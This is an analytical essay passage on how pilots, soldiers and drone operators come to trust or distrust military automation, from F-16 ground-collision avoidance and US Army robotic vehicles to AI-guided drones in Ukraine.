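But "crewed aircraft" also included fast jets. Anderson and colleagues point out that even the smallest guided weapons jets usually carry can kill friendly troops or civilians near the target when they hit it exactly. They also say that drone crews had found ways to talk to controllers in real time, though Anderson and colleagues couldn't give details in public. A controller who preferred any jet to a Reaper for attacking a single gunman in an alley may well have trusted the drone too little.

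In interviews, Macdonald and Schneider also asked controllers whether they would rather have one A-10 with a pilot aboard or ten flown remotely, and the controllers chose the one with a pilot aboard. This question comes closest to isolating the effect of the pilot's location, because the type of aircraft is the same. But the controllers may have assumed that the remote A-10s would have the usual delay and narrow view of drones. Askonas and Howard compared the question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 to choose between one horse and ten cars.

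A preference for pilots who share the danger would be undertrust of drones if the danger doesn't make those pilots better at the job. The danger could also make them worse. One controller told Macdonald and Schneider that if aircrew are afraid, they won't come. Askonas and Howard saw this as an argument for drones, whose pilots can ignore the risk. They added that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down any fixed-wing aircraft supporting ground troops, so the pilots had shared little of the danger.

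Pilots would face a real risk against an enemy with better air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Highlights the Value of Unmanned Aircraft* urges the Air Force to replace the Reapers it has lost in combat. If a commander thought the sky too dangerous for a crewed jet, a controller who insisted on waiting for one might get no air support.

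## Field studies of crash-avoidance systems and robotic combat vehicles

The drones that supported ground troops had human pilots, so controllers who doubted the drones may partly have doubted the pilots. Researchers have also studied American pilots and soldiers using machines that act by themselves. F-16 pilots mostly came to trust a system that takes the controls to keep the jet from hitting the ground. Soldiers who tested armed robotic vehicles in 2020 gave them low to moderate ratings and did many tasks by hand.

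### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have blacked out in a hard turn. Older safety systems sounded a warning, which is useless to an unconscious pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force brought it into the F-16 fleet in September 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*).

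*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the system's designers ranked three rules. The system must first avoid harming the pilot or the aircraft, then avoid getting in the way of the mission, and then avoid hitting the ground. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose, with invented figures, that one design prevents 98% of crashes and every pilot leaves it on. A second design would prevent 99.9% if every pilot left it on, but it annoys one in ten into switching it off, so it prevents only about 90%.

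To avoid annoying pilots, the system has to start its pull-up late, but early enough to clear the ground. Earlier developers had defined "too early" by height, which is a poor guide to danger. In a 5-g pull-up, a jet at speed *v* follows an arc with a radius of roughly R = v²/4g, because one of the five g's only holds the jet up. From a dive at angle γ, it loses a height of

h = R(1 − cos γ).

A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) needs about 140 metres of height to pull out, and each second of delay adds another 100. An alarm set at 240 metres would leave it one second to spare, but would sound continuously in a jet flying safely level at 150 metres.

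The developers therefore measured time instead. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The system has to start a recovery late enough that pilots won't object to it, but early enough to clear the ground. The developers call the time between these two limits the "nuisance budget".

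Waiting this long also avoids most of the false alarms that come with a rare danger. A pilot who is awake and oriented will normally have pulled up before the nuisance budget begins, so most jets still diving after that are in real danger. A Patriot crew can't wait to see whether a track turns away, because if the track is a missile, it may hit them.

During a recovery, the pilot can pull up harder but cannot roll or turn the jet. This is because in tests, a pilot's wrong input lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the jet lose hundreds of feet, according to remarks by Mark Skoog quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Skoog is a NASA engineer who worked on the flight tests and co-wrote the Lyons study. Pilots can still cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. They are therefore formally on the loop, but the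 system matters most when they are unable to supervise it.

### What the test pilots said

*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI), describes "fierce resistance" from pilots to the crash-avoidance system and dates its development to 1983 or earlier.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and then interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base who had flown with the system. False alarms mattered most to them, and they became much more accepting once they saw that the system didn't interfere. It also helped that they had watched it work reliably in tests, that it pulled up the way they had been trained to, and that they could see when it was about to act. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move toward each other as the jet nears the point of recovery.

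The study explains why these pilots accepted the system but reports no scores for how much they trusted it. Test pilots also see far more of a new system than other pilots do. Because Skoog and another co-author came from organisations that do flight testing, some pilots may have been less frank about their doubts.

Lyons and colleagues also worried about overtrust. Pilots who think the system will always step in might fly more aggressively, or use the arrowheads to judge how much lower they can safely go. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly exactly as they did before.

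How much riskier flying matters depends on how well the system copes with it. The system was meant to prevent up to 98% of historical crashes. If that figure held, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many potential crashes to cancel the benefit. If the system prevented only half of the potential crashes caused by deliberately flying lower, pilots who flew that way would cancel the benefit by getting into twice as many.

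### Trust after the first saves

In February 2015, five months after it entered service, the system was credited with saving an F-16 over Syria. The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, show four confirmed saves.

Operational pilots mostly welcomed Auto-GCAS. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, reported the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots and concluded that they generally trusted the system "appropriately". That trust was based partly on the lives it had saved. The pilots remained sceptical to a healthy degree and tended to blame faults on hardware. They also said that pilots' reputations did not suffer when the system activated, which the researchers had not expected. But the arrowheads did seem able to change how pilots flew, as Lyons and colleagues had feared.

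Interviews are weak evidence that pilots trust the system "appropriately", because four saves aren't enough to tell how often it stepped in needlessly or failed to step in. A pilot who correctly blames the hardware could still trust the system too much, because a jet with a failed sensor is no safer than one with bad software.

Most pilots also had little direct experience of the system. In a survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12% said it had ever activated while they were flying. The others had to judge it by their training, the arrowheads and what colleagues told them.

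There seems to be no published count of how many pilots switched the system off, which would be the most direct evidence of disuse. Richardson (2017) comes closest in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, which used data from 142 F-16 pilots, collected soon after the system entered service, to test a model linking how useful and easy to use they found the system with how they used it. The data supported the model. But the model treats use as a "latent variable", meaning one inferred from other measures, so it can't replace a record of whether pilots switched the system off.

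Pilots' shift from fierce resistance to general acceptance is still impressive, even though nobody seems to have published trust scores for the same pilots before and after the first saves. Without those scores, it's hard to tell how much of the shift came from the saves and how much came from a design with few false alarms, which had already won over the test pilots.

### Would pilots trust a robot wingman?

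During the interviews about ground-collision avoidance, researchers also asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about two systems they had never used in service. One, which had already flown in tests, would stop fighters from colliding in the air. The other was an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed jet that would fly itself and take orders from the lead pilot. The pilots read a short description of each system and named the biggest barrier to trusting it.

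Pilots' main worries about air-collision avoidance were reliability and interference. Fighter pilots fly close to other aircraft on purpose, to practise dogfights or look for battle damage, and a system that pushed them apart could spoil the manoeuvre or, in a tight formation, drive one jet into another. Some F-22 pilots thought the system could put them at a disadvantage in combat. Others saw value in it as a last resort if it was very reliable and hardly ever interfered.

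Pilots had broader objections to the wingman. They expected it to add to their already heavy workload, and they disliked having no human in its cockpit to make decisions. They also doubted that it could adapt to new situations, and some worried that it could be hacked or fly into them. But they could imagine sending it against targets too dangerous for a person to attack.

These answers can't show undertrust. The question assumed there was a barrier and did not ask how much the pilots trusted either system. The wingman was only a concept, so there was no performance to compare their opinions with.

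After the interviews, an expert showed many of the pilots a video of the air-collision system succeeding in a close, high-speed pass, and the researchers thought the pilots' trust rose almost immediately. There would have been a successful test to show whether the system worked 99% of the time or 60%, so the video should have changed the pilots' estimate of its reliability very little. The researchers recommended showing failures as well.

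Later studies put pilots in charge of simulated drones whose reliability varied. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes one in which an unreliable drone increased pilots' workload but did not lower their opinion of the reliable drones. This is an example of what Lee and See called specificity, in which people base their trust in each machine on how that machine performs. Joseph Lyons, who worked on the study, cautioned that it still needs to be replicated.

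Scielzo and Lin (2025), who work for CAE, a company that sells flight simulators, came closer to testing calibration in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. They put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, where each person directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed the software's confidence that each track was a real target and not a decoy. The researchers told participants to treat anything above 80% as a recommendation to attack, but participants could check these recommendations against each drone's own sensor data. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

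Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. Scielzo and Lin report that these ratings helped diagnose trust. The general questionnaires in the aviators' simulator study did not predict how much people used the automation, so asking about trust during the task may work better.

The design makes it hard to draw conclusions about workload, though. The software was set to be accurate for seven of the ten tracks in the two missions with an extra task, avoiding hostile boats, but for only two of ten in the two missions without it. A pilot might have trusted the software more in the busy missions because it was right more often, or because there was less time to check it.

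The 14 US Air Force pilots interviewed for *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine teammate. They would feel responsible for its early misbehaviour and might not lose trust in it, but they would be less forgiving once they thought it had matured. This leniency would make sense for early mistakes that training would correct, but it would be dangerous if the pilots went on excusing a fault that nobody was fixing.

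Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy instructor, told TWZ that naval aviators must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones. The article, *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, stresses the importance of flying with the drones. Flying together should help pilots learn what a drone can do, but equal trust is the wrong target if the drone is better than a person at some jobs and worse at others.

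### Twelve soldiers at Fort Carson

The US Army's robotic combat vehicles are armed and partly self-driving, and soldiers control them from inside another armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on 12 soldiers from one platoon who tried the robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight were operators and gunners for the robots, and the other four ran the two control vehicles. All had trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

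In live firing, each of the four robot crews faced seven engagements and needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify in each one. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Three crews scored between 600 and 689 out of 700, while the least experienced crew scored 299 because it was slow to find and hit its targets.

The soldiers rated the equipment much less favourably. They filled in questionnaires about the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings, the robot itself, and operating it during the firing. These are the average ratings.

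| | Trust in camera systems (0–100) | Robot is trustworthy (1–7) | Robot's autonomous ability (1–7) | Gunnery questionnaire (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot operators | 25.9 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 2.97 |
| Robot gunners | 50.6 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 3.34 |
| Control-vehicle operators | 52.3 | not asked | not asked | 2.15 |
| Control-vehicle gunners | 42.9 | not asked | not asked | 2.66 |

Opinions varied widely, and the standard deviation for trust in the cameras was more than 30 points in every role. The samples were also tiny. If soldiers answered in whole numbers, the operators' average ratings of the robot are consistent with seven responses and the gunners' with six. The robot crews had only eight soldiers, so some of them probably answered more than once or swapped jobs. With seven responses, the operators' published average and spread for autonomous ability fit only one pattern, six answers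 of 1, the lowest possible rating, and one of 4.

In discussions after each exercise, the soldiers said they worried about safety and reliability. The equipment was new to them, and when something went wrong, the cause was not always clear. Problems with the vehicle displays made it harder to follow what was happening outside. Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers did many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology, "even with substantial training".

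The researchers also counted words in recordings of four firing runs. Words about perceiving things, such as "look" and "saw", generally made up 6–8% of the talk, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. The researchers suggested that the share of these words might help show how well a team is working. But crews who find more targets may just have more to call out, and four runs are too few to tell.

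### Undertrust or good judgment?

The firing scores are weak evidence of undertrust, even though most crews did well with machines that they rated badly. The scores measured how quickly a crew found and hit its targets, so a crew could get full marks while steering by hand, even if the autonomous driving didn't work at all. Six of the seven engagements were also defensive, so they were probably a poor test of how well a robot drove itself in an attack.

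The crews had practical reasons not to use the autonomous driving. Its speed was limited, partly for safety, and it had technical faults. A soldier who takes the controls because the robot is too slow may do the same with a robot that never fails. The manual driving is therefore weaker evidence of distrust than the ratings are.

The gunners' poor ratings of the robot's autonomous driving are harder to explain, because the gunners hadn't used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators influenced them. Such influence could spread undertrust through a crew if the operator is wrong, but an operator who has just driven the robot is also a gunner's best source of information about it. Distrust may have spread between crew members at Fort Carson, although the fighter pilots' distrust of one drone did not spread to another.

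To show undertrust, researchers would need to know how often the robot failed when driving itself and under manual control, and how much harm each kind of failure did. Brewer and colleagues give none of these figures. They thought the soldiers' reaction might reflect the early state of the technology. Given the faults, caution seems a better explanation than undertrust, at least for the autonomous driving. Some soldiers may still have trusted a particular camera or function less than it deserved.

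### The Army's questionnaire for AI weapons

The Army's armaments researchers have tried to build a better measure of trust from the survey described in the first section, which covered 114 soldiers at six events. They applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions that people tend to answer in similar ways.

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a presentation from March 2025, named two factors. The first was whether the weapon follows the mission plan and works, and the second was negligence and danger. The published paper by Mezzacappa and colleagues reported a messier result with four factors. The third compared the weapon with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust counted against it. The analysis used answers from three of the events, which had 67 participants in total, a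 small number for this method.

I think the first two factors are worth keeping even if the questionnaire needs rewriting. A soldier can believe that an armed robot will probably do its job and still fear that it will shoot the wrong person. One soldier advised the engineers, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". The F-16 developers had also treated these as separate problems, and put avoiding harm to the pilot ahead of avoiding collisions with the ground.

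In a separate questionnaire, 88 soldiers gave written advice on designing autonomous weapons. They most often asked for simple, reliable weapons that wouldn't slow the unit down. They also wanted emergency stops and a clear display of the system's status, and they preferred joysticks to voice commands. These requests don't necessarily mean that the soldiers distrusted autonomy. A pilot who trusts Auto-GCAS still has a switch to cancel it, and having that switch may make the pilot more willing to leave the system on.

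In another questionnaire, 22 soldiers stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output, answering separately for a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle. This is close to asking for the threshold probability in the first section's rule for when to fire. Unlike answers to a general question about trust, these answers could show whether soldiers require more certainty when a mistake would kill someone.

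The researchers also collected data to study how trust changes. Eleven members of a platoon with an armed drone answered questions before and after training, and again after two levels of mock combat. At the live firing, soldiers worked in three groups whose drones had different levels of success. Comparing the groups could show whether trust followed performance, but the paper reports no trust scores, and the researchers were still processing their data.

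### What pilots and soldiers could see

An F-16 pilot and a robot operator learn about their machines from very different events.

| | Auto-GCAS | Robotic combat vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| It works | Usually nothing happens; a rare save becomes a story | The robot moves or the crew hits a target, though a person may have done most of the work |
| It acts wrongly | The pilot feels it at once | The crew may see it, if the displays are working |
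| It fails to act | The jet may crash | The crew can usually take over |
| The person does without it | No harm on nearly every flight, death on a few | More work for the crew |

Many pilots had feared that Auto-GCAS would be a nuisance, and they could easily learn whether it was. But a pilot who leaves it on for years without an activation has good evidence only that it doesn't interfere, and almost none that it will work in an emergency. The arrowheads help somewhat, because pilots can compare them with their own sense of the danger on an ordinary dive. They at least show that the system is following the ground, whereas the Gettysburg's crew couldn't tell from the IFF's silence whether the equipment was working.

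The stories pilots hear about Auto-GCAS are also biased toward its saves, because a pilot it fails to save probably won't survive to describe the failure. Unless accident investigators report the failures as widely as the Air Force reports the saves, pilots could trust the system too much.

The bias was in the opposite direction at Fort Carson. Soldiers saw display faults and a robot that drove slowly, but they couldn't tell from a good firing score whether the automation had helped. Bomb-disposal teams also saw many of their robots' failures, but they could see the benefit every time a robot went to a bomb in place of a person. The soldiers at Fort Carson were in an exercise where nobody was shooting at them, so they couldn't see whether a robot would have saved a life.

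The comparison also puts the robots at a disadvantage because the two systems were at different stages of development. Auto-GCAS had been in development for about 30 years when operational pilots received it, and pilots had strongly resisted it earlier in that period. The Fort Carson soldiers were judging unfinished equipment after weeks or months at most, so their low ratings don't mean that soldiers will reject a finished version.

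Ratings could also improve because of better displays or a persuasive demonstration, even if the driving did not. The F-16 developers had pilots fly the dives that the system would later have to assess, and based its timing on the results. In an equivalent trial for the robots, each crew would drive the same course by hand and in autonomous mode, in random order, while someone recorded every fault and takeover.

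## AI-guided drones and ground robots in Ukraine

The soldiers at Fort Carson tried an unfinished robot in an exercise and had little time to get used to it. In Ukraine, soldiers use new machines in combat every day, watch many of the results on a screen, and sometimes talk directly with the software's developers. If experience and quick feedback are enough for soldiers to learn how far to trust a machine, those in Ukraine should judge theirs unusually well.

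Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. Many carry explosives and crash into the target. The fullest study is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Kateryna Bondar wrote it using dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so many of the interviewees had a commercial interest in the technology.

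### From the pilot's hands to the software

An FPV pilot steers entirely by hand, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds. A truck doing 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

Jamming is a bigger problem near the target. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so a nearby jammer easily overpowers a distant pilot's signal. If both transmit at equal power, with the pilot 10 km from the drone and the jammer 250 metres from it, the jammer's signal is (10,000/250)², or 1,600, times stronger when it reaches the drone. Bondar reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200–300 metres. A drone flying at 90 km/h would take about ten seconds to cross that distance, and the pilot couldn't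 steer it during that time.

Last-mile guidance steers the drone during those seconds. A small onboard computer stores an image of the pilot's chosen target and flies the drone towards that target, with or without the link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells such a module for roughly $70, according to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

Manufacturers told Bondar that VGI-9 was among the most widely used systems. Its screen shows the pilot how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the jamming gets too bad, the pilot can switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it gets through. The pilot then looks for a target in an enlarged part of the picture, confirms it and activates the lock. After that the drone flies itself, but the pilot can still nudge it towards a weak spot if the link is working.

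| Stage | The pilot | The software | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for a target in the video | On some drones, marks possible targets | Decoys, camouflage, fog, darkness, too few pixels |
| Lock | Chooses an object and activates the lock | Outlines it, and may move the aim point to something it recognises | It outlines the wrong object |
| Final flight | Can make small corrections while the link lasts | Follows the image and steers | It loses the target in shadow or trees |
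| Impact | May have no picture | Flies into the target | It hits a tank without destroying it |

The pilot approves the attack, as a human in the loop does, but may be unable to stop it once the drone has locked onto its target. The longer the range of the lock, the longer the drone may fly unsupervised. DroneXL (2026) reports that early modules from the company NORDA had a range of 400 metres, and that the fifth version of its software reached 2,000 metres by summer 2025. At 90 km/h, the unsupervised flight could have grown from 16 seconds to 80, which is enough time for a civilian car to drive up to the target.

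### How a lock fails

Simple guidance systems track a target as a patch of pixels. When a vehicle drives into shadow or behind a line of trees, the patch changes and the drone can lose the vehicle. Kateryna Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

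Newer software also recognises kinds of object, which helps it find the vehicle again. "Mex", a pilot in Ukraine's 58th Brigade, told Pavlov and Hunder (2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*) that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. He said that if he places the aim point imprecisely while still far from a car, the software moves it onto the car. When two vehicles are close together, this feature could presumably move the aim to the wrong one.

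Distance makes all these problems worse. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. By a rough calculation, a camera with a 120-degree view and a picture 720 pixels wide takes in about 1,730 metres of landscape at that distance, so a seven-metre tank spans about three pixels. At 100 metres the tank spans about 15. A lens with a 30-degree view would increase this to about 19 pixels at 500 metres, but it would give the pilot the narrow "soda straw" view that ground controllers disliked in larger drones.

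The enemy can also change what the target looks like. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them to confuse image recognition, Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A drone pilot might recognise a disguised aircraft even when the software doesn't.

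### What pilots use it for

Stepanenko's June 2025 conclusion that neither army was using AI drones at scale is now out of date for last-mile guidance. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it contracted for that year. By early 2026, according to DroneXL, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules. In October 2026, Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Ukraine and Russia were both using AI-powered drones and that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

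Choosing targets without a person is still much rarer. In 2026 Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was "still missing" on both sides, and in September the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

Mex relied on guidance because he had no real alternative. Describing a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, he said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without guidance. This doesn't necessarily mean he thinks the software is very reliable. If jamming is certain to cut the link, a pilot steering by hand will almost always miss, so even guidance that works one time in three is worth using. With a clear link, a skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time would do better to steer the same drone by hand. Bomb-disposal teams reasoned in much the same way when they sent out robots they had little faith in.

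Some soldiers and developers have avoided the technology. The manufacturer who complained about the 500-metre limit also called machine vision "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones but better on fixed-wing aircraft flying longer distances. Around the same time, a Ukrainian company commander said that forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that jammers can't affect. According to CSIS, operators of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that has hit Russian oil refineries, let it fly parts of the route by itself but mostly flew the final approach by hand.

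There seems to be no published count of how often pilots with a guidance module choose not to use it, and no interview in which a pilot describes switching it off in flight. Reported hit rates wouldn't show this either, because a pilot who distrusts the lock can choose never to engage it, and the flight then looks like any other flown by hand.

In a March 2025 GZERO Media interview, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said that people in every branch she had talked to told her "we don't trust technology yet" and wanted humans in the loop for that reason. Some of the same forces were already using last-mile guidance, which would make sense if soldiers trusted the software to follow a target but not to choose one. Lee and See called this kind of distinction specificity, and here it seems well founded.

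Interceptor drones divide the work between pilot and software in a similar way. In a demonstration that DroneXL (2026) described in June, the pilot of a P1-SUN interceptor flew towards a decoy of a Shahed, the long-range attack drone Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Once the decoy's shape was clear on the screen, the pilot set the software to follow it, let go of the sticks, and then pressed a button to strike. Software may deserve more trust here than over a battlefield, because the open sky around a Shahed has fewer objects that could disrupt the software's lock on the target.

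### Who reports the hit rates

Front-line operators told Bondar that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%. Her interviewees in several military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, gave Kyiv Independent preliminary results from one brigade that used his products.

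| Who gave the figure | Flown by hand | With guidance | Interest in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line operators (CSIS) | 10–15%, or 30–50% for the highly skilled | Not given | No product to sell, though a low figure supports a request for better drones |
| Military and company interviewees (CSIS) | 10–20% | 70–80% | Companies want sales; the armed forces want funding and fewer pilots at the front |
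| Azhnyuk (Kyiv Independent) | 20% | 80% | He sells the module |

Bondar also writes that guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These numbers follow from the same hit rates, so they are not separate confirmation. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average, which is about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

None of these sources defines exactly what counts as an attempt, and the definition can change the apparent benefit of guidance. In a hypothetical example, half of all drones crash or lose their signal before the pilot finds a target. Of the rest, 40% of manually flown drones and 80% of guided drones hit their targets. Counted from launch, the hit rates are 20% and 40%, so guidance doubles the hits. Comparing the manual rate per launch (20%) with the guided rate per target lock (80%) would instead suggest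 a fourfold improvement. Units may also save guided drones for their best pilots or for large, easy targets, which would make guidance look more effective than it is.

The hit rate without guidance also changes. Makarchuk, a Ukrainian drone specialist quoted by Euromaidan Press in September 2025, said the share of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling. A hit rate from early 2025 could therefore be too high for 2026, even if the software has not got worse.

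Other impressive numbers measure different things. A pamphlet from the maker of the Bumblebee, another AI drone, advertised more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many hit their targets (the pamphlet is quoted in a New York Times Magazine article reproduced by the AI Incident Database). NORDA's office has a board of confirmed hits, but calculating a hit rate would also require the number of misses. DroneXL's headline gives a 70% "kill rate" for AI drones linked to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, but destroying a target is harder than hitting it. According to CSIS, VGI-9 may guide a drone to a tank without hitting a part weak enough to destroy the tank.

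The rates support Mex's basic claim that guidance helps under jamming. The military and company interviewees agree on this, and the physics makes it likely. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and a pilot who expected an 80% chance of success on every launch would probably be trusting the drone too much.

### Telling friend from foe

Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from cheap analogue cameras can distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. ZIR, another system she describes in the CSIS study, has separate categories for infantry, civilian cars and tanks, but these don't identify which side someone is on.

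Pilots therefore have to identify the target before they lock on. Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, includes a planning application that drone operators use to avoid friendly fire. Like the Gettysburg's crew, a pilot using such a map depends on other people to keep the information up to date.

Better guidance also makes a mistaken identification more dangerous. A friendly vehicle attacked by mistake will probably survive if the drone hits 15% of the time, but probably not if it hits 75% of the time. A unit that keeps making the same number of mistakes will therefore hit its own side five times as often. The threshold probability from the first section does not change, because better guidance increases the benefit of a correct attack and the harm of a wrong one in the same proportion.

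A Ukrainian drone-maker has confirmed one test in which no person chose the targets, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Two years before the report, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Software can choose targets this way without telling friend from enemy if commanders are sure that only enemies are in the area. If one in 20 people there were friendly, software that detected people perfectly would still pick a friendly target 5% of the time. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage.

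Russia may have gone further in automating strikes, but the evidence is weak. In a 2025 report, Stepanenko cited a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert who said that a new Russian drone selects its own targets and strikes without human authorisation. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in groups of two to six. Yet in 2026 she said that Russian operators still had to determine the target before the drone pursued it. Outside experts can identify a drone's camera and processor more easily than they can establish which decisions Russian units leave to it. Merlin Hipp, who runs the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that data from Russian ZALA attack drones showed their AI getting "better and better", but his company works with Ukraine and sells a competing technology. Neither source includes Russian operators' accounts of how far they trust the software.

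The pressure to let weapons fire without human approval is greater in air defence. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor as designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each one. It argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. That is plausible when only enemy drones are in the air, but Ukrainian aircraft also fly during these attacks, as the loss of the F-16 in 2024 showed.

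### Software that searches the video

Ukrainian forces also use AI to search drone footage for targets. Vezha, a video system connected to Delta, uses software called Avengers to detect possible targets, which people check before a unit attacks. The Cipher Brief says that Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" targets that AI identifies, and says this has already happened in Gaza.

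The number alone doesn't establish that. It comes to one detection every 50 seconds, day and night, which would be too many for one analyst. If ten were on duty at all times and divided the work evenly, each would have more than eight minutes per detection. The workload also depends on how unevenly detections arrive and how many are worth attacking, and The Cipher Brief reports neither these facts nor the number of analysts. It recommends treating approval rates near 100% as a warning sign. Such a rate would be a good reason to look more closely, although it could also result from a good detector.

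Overlooking targets that the software misses may be just as serious. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in trials at the front, human pilots often spotted targets that AI-assisted drones had missed. The model had trained on footage of Russian tanks in fields and "still misses quite a lot of stuff". Analysts who look only where the software has drawn a box will miss whatever it missed, and they won't find out unless somebody else spots it.

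Hipp claimed that his company's model could identify Russian equipment with over 80% certainty. That figure is the model's own estimate, and it is reliable only if the model correctly identifies about 80 of every 100 objects it labels with 80% certainty. Even then, the figure would not show how many vehicles the model failed to label. A remark in Martyshchenko's October 2026 Radio Liberty report gives the opposite impression to the officer's, saying that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it even when a person may not see it at all. Both accounts could be true of different software or targets, and a soldier who has seen only one of these results will probably expect too much or too little of the AI.

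Ukraine's acoustic network, Zvook, uses microphones to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. Bondar reports that many Ukrainian radars stay off by default, to avoid attracting attacks, and that crews now use radar mainly in response to Zvook's alerts. If Zvook misses a weapon, the radar may therefore stay off. When a new weapon appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model. Until they update it, crews have less reason to trust that silence from the network means the sky is clear.

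### Robots on the ground

Ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies, evacuate wounded soldiers and fight. Kakissis reported in June 2026 that Ukraine was shifting front-line duties from soldiers to these machines (*In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role*). Their driving is much less automated than an FPV drone's last seconds of flight. Al Jazeera's *What Do Ukraine's Robot Soldiers Mean For The Future Of Warfare* reported in May 2026 that human operators still controlled the robots and that uneven ground could stop them.

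In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving ones returned to Ukrainian lines. Operators drove all the robots remotely, so trusting one is much like trusting a bomb-disposal robot, in that the operator mostly needs the radio and the tracks to keep working.

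According to The Cipher Brief, armed robots held front-line positions for 45 consecutive days in late 2025, with a reload every 48 hours. The US Army allowed its armed SWORDS robots to do far less in Iraq. One reason for the difference may be that a robot holding a position alone has no friendly soldiers beside it to shoot by mistake. But the 45 days are a single success that Ukrainian officials chose to publicise, presenting it as a first in modern warfare. To judge how far to trust such a robot, a commander would also need to know about positions that robots lost and how often the robots stopped working.

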